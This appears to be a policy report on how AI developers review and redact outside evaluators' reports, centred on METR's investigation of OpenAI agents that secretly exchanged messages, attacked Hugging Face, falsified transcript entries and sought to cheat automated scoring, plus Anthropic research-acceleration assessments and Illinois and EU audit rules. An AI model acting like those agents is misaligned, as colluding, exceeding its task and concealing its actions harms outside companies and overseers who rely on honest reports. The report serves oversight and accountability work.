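METR described how companies reviewed two 2026 reports in enough detail to trace some of the changes. For the first, METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For the second, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In both cases the audited company could redact any non-public information.

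### Seven questions about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

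Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August to examine a fuller set of the agents' transcripts. They spent six days there in all and published on 26 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

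The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and limited the investigators to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
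7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question was fair, because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. It was also convenient for OpenAI, since part of the answer is that the test was faulty.

METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The other six questions closely resemble items on that list, but the agreement left out three more: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Readers can see these omissions because METR's list was already public.

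### What the scope left out

None of the seven questions covers how well OpenAI protected against such an attack or responded to it. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Under these terms, the evaluator in the opening example could have described the agent's unauthorised action but not assessed the monitor that missed it.

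OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It told the investigators that it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store through which the agents later exchanged messages. Checking whether this was the first time was outside the investigation's scope. The end date is easier to defend, because OpenAI placed the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July, and both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the view that the agents lost access then.

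However, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation's date limits kept the investigators from examining either fact, though OpenAI disclosed both in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. The investigators had no chance to read it beforehand, although OpenAI had read theirs, and confirming its claims was also out of scope.

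The end date even weakened a conclusion about events inside the agreed period. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages on the message board. The company copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the record, but they had no transcripts from those last days and couldn't rule it out.

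OpenAI loosened other limits when the investigators asked. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss relevant agents. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and estimated from the results that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

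This extra access probably improved the report's accuracy more than any change to the contract's wording would have. Wijk and colleagues significantly expanded and revised their findings after each return visit. On the third, for example, they learned that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But OpenAI chose whether to allow each return visit, and if it had stopped after the planned two days, the investigators could have published only a much thinner report.

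About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running the model again to see how it behaved in other situations.

Part of the gap has since narrowed. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR published the results in October. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. However, they tested the monitoring system in general and did not investigate how it had performed during the earlier attack.

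### Thirty excerpts instead of a hundred

The investigators first wrote a private report for OpenAI, with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest in curly brackets and used angle brackets for any part whose meaning they weren't sure of.

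A paraphrase can preserve what an agent planned to do, but readers lose the agent's own words. One verbatim excerpt, from an agent that had just discovered the message board, begins "OH MY GOD!" In a paraphrased excerpt from an agent that had just falsified an entry in its own transcript, the investigators replaced the agent's exclamation with the word "Excitement". Two of the seven questions concern the agents' reasoning and attempts at concealment, and the agents' exact wording is some of the best evidence for answering them. Where an excerpt is paraphrased, readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation.

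The limit on quotations would not in itself make the report more favourable to OpenAI, as long as the investigators chose which thirty to quote. It would have been worse if OpenAI had deleted only the most alarming excerpts. Unlike a silent deletion, the brackets also show readers where the limit applied.

OpenAI removed other details as intellectual property, including some figures about the scale of the data, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The name hardly matters, but the training context may matter more because it could help other researchers work out why this model was so persistent. The investigators themselves left out some search terms that named outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident. This omission protected those services more than OpenAI.

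OpenAI and the investigators agreed on wording to describe the redactions. According to the redaction statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The investigators marked even a partly hidden name, so they probably did not overlook anything major. More was lost earlier, because there were questions the investigators never had permission to ask.

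### Changes to emphasis and tone

OpenAI's comments went well beyond secrets and factual errors. In response, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. As far as their description shows, OpenAI could suggest these edits but not impose them.

In a footnote, the investigators wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Steele and colleagues could only suspect this kind of self-restraint among the scientists whom Coca-Cola funded, but these investigators confirmed that a similar pressure influenced them.

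They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions despite these tradeoffs, and that OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied extra data on request. Several of the published findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, which gives this defence some support. When the attack began, over 90% of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified.

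But a report can have accurate findings and still be too gentle. Without the earlier drafts, outside readers can't tell whether the investigators removed an unfair phrase or a fair one, or whether they moved a finding from the top to halfway down. The published text also thanks OpenAI several times and calls the investigation an "excellent precedent". The praise may be deserved, since few companies have let outsiders examine a live security incident. Given the footnote, though, readers can't know how much of it was meant to encourage another invitation.

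METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. A senator who relies on the report's opening pages gets the emphasis that the investigators chose after hearing from OpenAI.

OpenAI's products may also have influenced the report. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent's innocent-looking code submission was malicious. This problem could arise without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and it could remain even if the investigators had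 complete control over the text.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic removed a far larger share of the evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

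METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a strong reason and not only a commercial one, because people worried about the speed of AI progress would not want a report to help Anthropic's competitors go faster.

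METR could still give its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can check part of the case for the main estimate because METR published an analysis of AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

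The index alone is inconclusive. Other ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader who suspects that the true figure is nearer 1.4 can't see the internal evidence that METR found more informative.

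### What readers can no longer check

The biggest gap may be the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that could stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that no bottleneck has been observed, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Forecasts depend heavily on this point, because research at Anthropic might stay at about twice its old pace if a bottleneck is close but could keep accelerating if there is none. Readers can't see which bottlenecks METR looked for or how thoroughly it ruled them out.

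Mowshowitz infers that METR's private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR was more cautious about the hidden evidence. It wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might therefore have reached a noticeably different number. So readers have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence as well as its honesty, whereas with a redaction that hides the log behind a simple count of failures, they mainly have to trust that the evaluator counted honestly.

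METR tried to show how much was left out by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so METR had to keep parts of the description vague.

Some readers thought the public evidence was enough. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing only that it "may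 imminently meet" the threshold.

The missing evidence matters more because the threshold is exactly two. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and well above that figure, so reading the internal data slightly differently could change the answer.

Anthropic's preferred answer is also hard to guess. A finding of rapid progress could attract investors as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, but it could also bring tougher regulation. A drug company with a failed trial has a simpler motive, which is to hide the result. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its redactions to push the estimate up or down, though outsiders would struggle to detect it if it had.

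### Parliament asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions and asked for the complete report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

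Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He acknowledged the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because White's stated objection was that the information could help other developers, and the committee does not develop AI. The risk of a leak, which grows with every additional reader, would be a more persuasive reason to refuse. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few committee members or technical advisers read the report on its premises. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

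### Did review reverse a conclusion?

Anthropic's redaction right did not prevent METR from criticising the company. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

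Anthropic could have redacted non-public figures, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) includes the finding that the company's models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Without access to the private version of the Risk Report, METR might not have known how uncertain the company was.

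Anthropic had more power over a review of the same risk report's section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed older terms than those Anthropic announced in October. The company could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made some minor changes to wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

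The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

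That last point was especially useful because Jurkovic and colleagues told readers that the missing material mattered and that it was unfavorable to Anthropic's monitoring. Anyone who had read only Anthropic's public report could then lower their opinion of the monitoring without seeing the examples.

The company with the strongest right on paper removed the least.

| Report | What the company could do | What it removed |
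|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most verbatim reasoning excerpts and some technical details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The subject of each report explains much of this pattern. Jurkovic and colleagues were commenting on an argument that Anthropic had already written up, and they had seen only the internal version of its report, so they had few new secrets to reveal. The acceleration assessment was about how the company trains its models, which is what its competitors would most like to know. A veto may do harm even when it goes unused, as Anthropic's did in October, because the reviewers knew about it while they were writing and nobody can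 observe what they would have written without it.

No evidence has emerged that review reversed a conclusion in any of these reports. But this rests mainly on METR's own account, because the public has not seen the drafts, and an evaluator that changed a conclusion to keep its access would have little reason to say so. METR has been open about tone and judgement calls, which makes it less likely that it is hiding something worse. Its disclosures also show that companies can influence a report without using their formal rights.

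## What do AI audit laws and standards say about review?

A developer that dislikes METR's reports can stop inviting METR, but a law that requires outside audits removes that choice for the audits it covers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. A platform may remove confidential information from the published report, along with details that could harm its users or its security, but it must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for the removals. Regulators can then compare the two versions and judge whether a cut protected sensitive information or only the platform's reputation.

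Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but that neither required an independent audit.

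### How the Illinois audit will work

From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

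The Act requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving the developer's model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. For example, a model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these and related duties. In its report, the auditor must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed.

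The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This right is stronger than METR's access at Anthropic, which depends on the company's continued agreement. However, the developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

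Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on embedded assessments that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. Even if the auditor leaves with nothing, the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

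The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the Act's audit provisions entitle them only to a redacted version. The officials who enforce the Illinois law may therefore see no more of the audit than the public does, whereas EU regulators receive the full text. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

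### What an Illinois developer may remove

A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

An auditor could well report the monitoring failure in the opening example, because a developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. On these grounds, the developer could fairly remove an explanation of how the monitor works. To remove the fact that the monitor failed, it would have to argue that the failure itself is a trade secret or that disclosing it would endanger security. The security argument might be reasonable until the developer fixes the flaw, but the Act does not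 require the developer to restore the passage afterwards.

Illinois took this redaction clause almost word for word from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Illinois law closely tracks the structure of New York's amended RAISE Act. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has a comparable audit duty. Developers in those states mainly redact documents they wrote themselves, and the right to redact adds little because they can leave out an awkward sentence from the start. In Illinois, the same right also applies to an outside auditor's criticism of the developer.

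The lead auditor signs the report before the developer redacts it, so the signed report can't include a statement about the redactions like those METR publishes. Readers get the developer's justification for the redactions but not necessarily the auditor's opinion of it. The two sides could agree on a later statement by the auditor, but the Act doesn't require one, and the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality.

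### What a legal duty changes

From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state every year, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The biggest change is that a developer won't be able to drop out of an audit unnoticed. Anyone will be able to check which developers owe an audit report, so a missing report will be a strong warning sign.

A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. These fines are small for the companies the law covers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company with a very damaging report might prefer to pay the fine, but it would have to explain to customers and investors why it hadn't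 published the report.

A legal duty to have an audit doesn't make the auditor independent of the company. The factories in Gujarat had such a duty too, and their auditors still filed false reports. Illinois has adopted none of the reforms that worked there, such as assigning auditors at random. It bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract.

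Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and an auditing job. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and how they manage them, but it has no waiting period or oversight body of this kind.

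A developer could change auditors partway through an audit. The 30-day limit starts when the developer receives a report, and the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Suppose an auditor raises the monitoring failure with the developer's engineers in March, and the developer replaces the auditor in April. The Act doesn't require the developer to disclose the change, and readers might see only the second auditor's report. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU's disclosure rule for preliminary credit ratings.

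The developer also keeps some control over the audit's scope, because much of the audit concerns its own promises. A framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity and internal use of models, but the developer decides what to promise on each. Missing an action is plainly a deviation if the developer promised to review every action by its agents, but the auditor may have nothing to report if the developer promised only to maintain "appropriate monitoring". Vague promises are also legally safer, since a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. The developer can weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

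Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check a company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Then the developer in the example could not avoid criticism by making its promise vaguer.

An Illinois developer will have more reason to contest a finding of non-compliance than a company in a voluntary evaluation would, because the attorney general could use the finding to support a lawsuit. The developer's lawyers may argue over whether a deviation was "material" or compliance was "substantial", since both words are open to interpretation.

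The state will have other sources of information besides the audit. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the missed action in the example was serious enough, the state would hear about it even if the audit report did not mention it. The public would probably learn less, because incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly reports, due from 2029, will give only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

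### What the EU code asks of AI developers

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to document external evaluations in a report on each model and to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on access for dangerous capability tests, point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access, which they believe match the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they get minimal background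 information. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. At the highest level, evaluators can examine the model's internals in full, adjust its training and get comprehensive information.

A developer could therefore call access appropriate when the evaluator considers it far too limited. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest level of access may suit a minor update, while the highest may be necessary when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Full control over a report's wording does little to help if an evaluator with the lowest level of access never had a chance to find the problem.

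It was also still unclear in mid-2026 what would make an evaluator independent enough. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, sought experts' views on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have under the code. If the Commission decides that an independent evaluator can't give the developer a right to approve its findings, developers that sign the code will have a reason to drop such terms.

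### What AEF-1 adds

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the standard requires that evaluators have enough technical access, computing power and time, and that they have autonomy over the scope, the methods and how they present their results. Autonomy over presentation is hard to reconcile with letting the company edit the wording.

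SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published the principles it follows when applying the standard. It shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction. Developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also discloses any funding it received and whether its access was too limited to assess the model properly.

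| Question | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | SecureBio's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator? | The platform | The developer | The developer, since it grants access |
| Who pays? | The platform | The developer | Sometimes the developer, to cover costs |
| Who besides the company has a right to the full report? | Regulators | Nobody under the audit provisions | Nobody named |
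| What may the company have removed? | Confidential information and details that could do harm | What it must remove for trade secrets, security, public safety or other laws | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings |
| Must the company give reasons? | Yes, to regulators | Yes, to the public, as far as secrecy allows | Not mentioned, but SecureBio indicates whether removals affect its conclusions |

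SecureBio's principles protect unfavourable findings more explicitly than the Illinois law does, but they don't cover what happens if the developer and the evaluator disagree about whether a passage is confidential. In the opening example, the developer would call the passage about its logs a business secret, the evaluator would call it an unfavourable finding, and both might be right.

SecureBio also withholds some test tasks from the developer and reports overall scores, so that the developer can't train its next model to pass specific tasks. This makes factual review less useful, because a developer that sees only an overall score may not notice that a faulty task or a wrong setting produced it.

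AEF-1 doesn't bind developers, and evaluators don't always get the terms they want. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to the standard, but METR accepted OpenAI's right to approve its report that same month and again the following June. SecureBio applies its principles to every assessment and names GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as its most recent example, but OpenAI's published contract excerpt requires written approval of an assessor's text. SecureBio may have negotiated different terms, or OpenAI may use its approval right only to check for confidential information, and outsiders can't tell which without the contract.

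AEF-1 also doesn't ensure that an evaluator will get access or keep it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams were at most partly independent if they designed a test but didn't control the resources it ran on, which were computing power, data, funding and access to models. The projects were very different from an audit inside a leading developer, but METR's team at Anthropic also relies on resources it doesn't control.

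### Standards for the quality of the evidence

Other standards focus more on the quality of an evaluation than on who controls the report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The first level matches the best current practice, and the second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels.

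Such a label would help readers of an Illinois report, because two auditors could both conclude that a developer had substantially complied even if one had only read its policies and the other had tested its monitors. The Act requires a description of the methods, but a customer may not have the expertise to judge them. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Directors would then at least know what the chief executive had redacted, even if they disagreed with it.

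The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten member governments and institutions, including the EU, the United States and Kenya. In July 2026 its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* set out best practice for outside evaluators. It covers tests that a computer can grade, but not how to interpret the results. Evaluators should record every setting they tried and keep full logs, which would help them defend a finding if the company disputed it.

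The document's glossary also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators prepare and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work on the model. The evaluator could then decide where to put the main finding before anyone knew whether it was embarrassing. If the finding later moved from the first page to the tenth, the evaluator would have to justify the change. But the definition doesn't require the evaluator to publish the plan, so outsiders might have nothing to compare the report with.

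The network's members have not settled what evaluators should disclose. UK AISI lists this as an open question for the network, along with how flexible a standard report template should be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes giving readers enough detail to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and enabling other evaluators to repeat it where feasible.

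Developers have been more cautious. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum recommends confidentiality agreements and giving assessors only the information they need. It leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to developers. The Forum lists protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially sensitive information as future work, so it has put off the question that pre-release review raises. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers how to assess models' capabilities and safeguards and how to check whether the tests are valid.

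### What happens to the draft

The Illinois rules on audit reports apply only to the finished report. The Act doesn't specify whether a developer may read a draft, how long it may take to respond or who decides on changes. A contract could limit the developer to factual review or give it much more power. A right to approve the findings might conflict with the Act's requirements for an "independent" audit and "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Act doesn't identify those standards. It doesn't require AI auditors to follow the Yellow Book, for example.

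An Illinois auditor could change a report's emphasis and tone in response to the developer's comments without telling anyone, unlike the Hugging Face investigators, who disclosed such changes. The redaction rules wouldn't apply, because softening a sentence before signing the report is not redaction.

The developer will also publish the high-level summary, which many people will read instead of the report. The Act doesn't specify who writes it. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer follows its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A summary could comply with that rule and still present the favorable findings first.

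An auditor who thinks the published version hides something important may have no protected way to report it. The Act protects whistleblowing by employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it appears to cover only the developer's own staff. Other laws might protect outside auditors, but this Act gives them no right to show the attorney general what the developer removed.

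## Which review rights can an evaluator safely grant?

Because the Illinois Act doesn't cover drafts, auditors there will have to settle the company's review rights by contract, as AI evaluators already do. Four questions help to tell safe rights from dangerous ones:

1. Can the company use the right to change or remove a conclusion?
2. Can readers see that the company used it?
3. Who decides if the two sides disagree?
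4. When does the right end?

The first question, whether the company can change the conclusion, matters most. If it can't, it can at worst delay the report or make it less detailed. If it can, the damage depends on the answers to the other questions. A quiet edit gives readers less warning than a refusal to publish an announced report, because they can at least notice that the report is missing.

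The four questions and the verdicts below are this report's synthesis. Nobody has tested a review clause on its own, so the evidence comes from other fields and a few AI reports. Some verdicts rest mostly on logic. For the rights worth granting, the table describes a carefully drafted version of each right.

| Right | Can it change a conclusion? | Can readers see its use? | Who settles a dispute? | When does it end? | Verdict |
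|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual review | Only if the evaluator agrees | Yes, in a published log | Evaluator | After about three weeks | Grant |
| Attached reply | No | Yes | No ruling needed | On publication | Grant |
| Capped delay | No | Yes, if the report gives the dates | The contract fixes the limit | On a set date | Grant |
| Redaction within listed categories | Sometimes, by removing the evidence for it | Yes, if the report marks each gap | Neutral reviewer | When the material stops being sensitive | Grant with safeguards |
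| Approval | Yes | Rarely | Company | Often never | Refuse |
| Edits to conclusions or tone | Yes | No | Company | On publication | Refuse |
| Silent exit | Yes, by hiding the whole report | No | Company | When the company approves disclosure | Refuse |
| Secret terms | Indirectly | No | Company | Often never | Refuse |
| Narrowing the scope after work begins | Yes | Only if the evaluator may disclose it | Company | When the work ends | Refuse |

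### Rights worth granting

The evidence for factual review is moderate. Other inspectors use it widely and Andrew Green's British review was favourable, but nobody has compared drafts with the published versions. Brundage and colleagues would also let a company supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. This is fair because a conclusion can be wrong when the evaluator hasn't seen a relevant document, but it also lets the company bargain over tone. An evaluator can limit the bargaining by considering only objections that identify an error or come with new evidence.

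The right to attach a reply is the safest in the table because the company's words appear under its own name. The support for it is its long use in government auditing rather than any measurement of how replies affect readers. A company with a large press office could still draw attention away from a short finding with a long reply, so the contract should limit the reply's length and require both documents to be published together.

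The case for allowing a short delay is mostly logical, and it holds only if the delay applies to every report. Three weeks would normally be enough, with an extension if the company hasn't fixed a security flaw. The extension should end when the company fixes the flaw or on a set date, whichever comes first. If the company plans to release the model in ten days, three weeks is too long, and the evaluator should be free to publish at least the conclusion before the release.

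Redaction within listed categories is harder to judge, because the evidence is mainly METR's own accounts of a few reports. A list works best if it lets the company remove explanations, such as how its monitor works, but not outcomes, such as the fact that the monitor failed, how often it failed or how serious the failures were. Without an outside arbiter, whoever wins the argument about what counts as a trade secret controls what the report discloses. Brundage and colleagues want disagreements over redaction to go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

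### Rights to refuse

Betty Dong's thyroid study, which came out seven years late, is strong evidence that sponsors can use an approval right to suppress a valid finding. How often they do so is unknown. OpenAI appears to have used its approval right with restraint so far, but an evaluator can't count on that when it signs a contract. An audited company can protect its secrets with redactions and correct errors through factual review, so it doesn't need an approval right for either.

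A company could even promise in advance to reproduce an independently written report, without redactions, in its model card, the document that developers publish about a new model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed this among several possible publication arrangements in a survey of AI developers. Because the company makes the promise before anyone knows the results, its decision to publish can't depend on whether they are flattering. This arrangement would suit tests that involve few secrets.

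The evidence against letting a company edit conclusions or tone is moderate. Articles presented many unfavourable antidepressant trials as successes, but it isn't known how far sponsors were responsible. An evaluator can't stop a company from suggesting softer wording, and some suggestions will be right. But it can send the company the evidence first and withhold the overall judgement, as US stock analysts do.

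Silent exit fails three of the four tests outright. The argument against it is mainly mathematical, with some support from how bond issuers behave, and there is no sign so far that an AI company has used it. A company should still be able to leave a voluntary evaluation, as long as the evaluator has the right to tell the public that the company left and at what stage.

Secret terms prevent readers from judging how much to trust a report, even though they don't alter it directly. Evidence that publishing the terms improves reports is limited. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure may improve audits that the client pays for.

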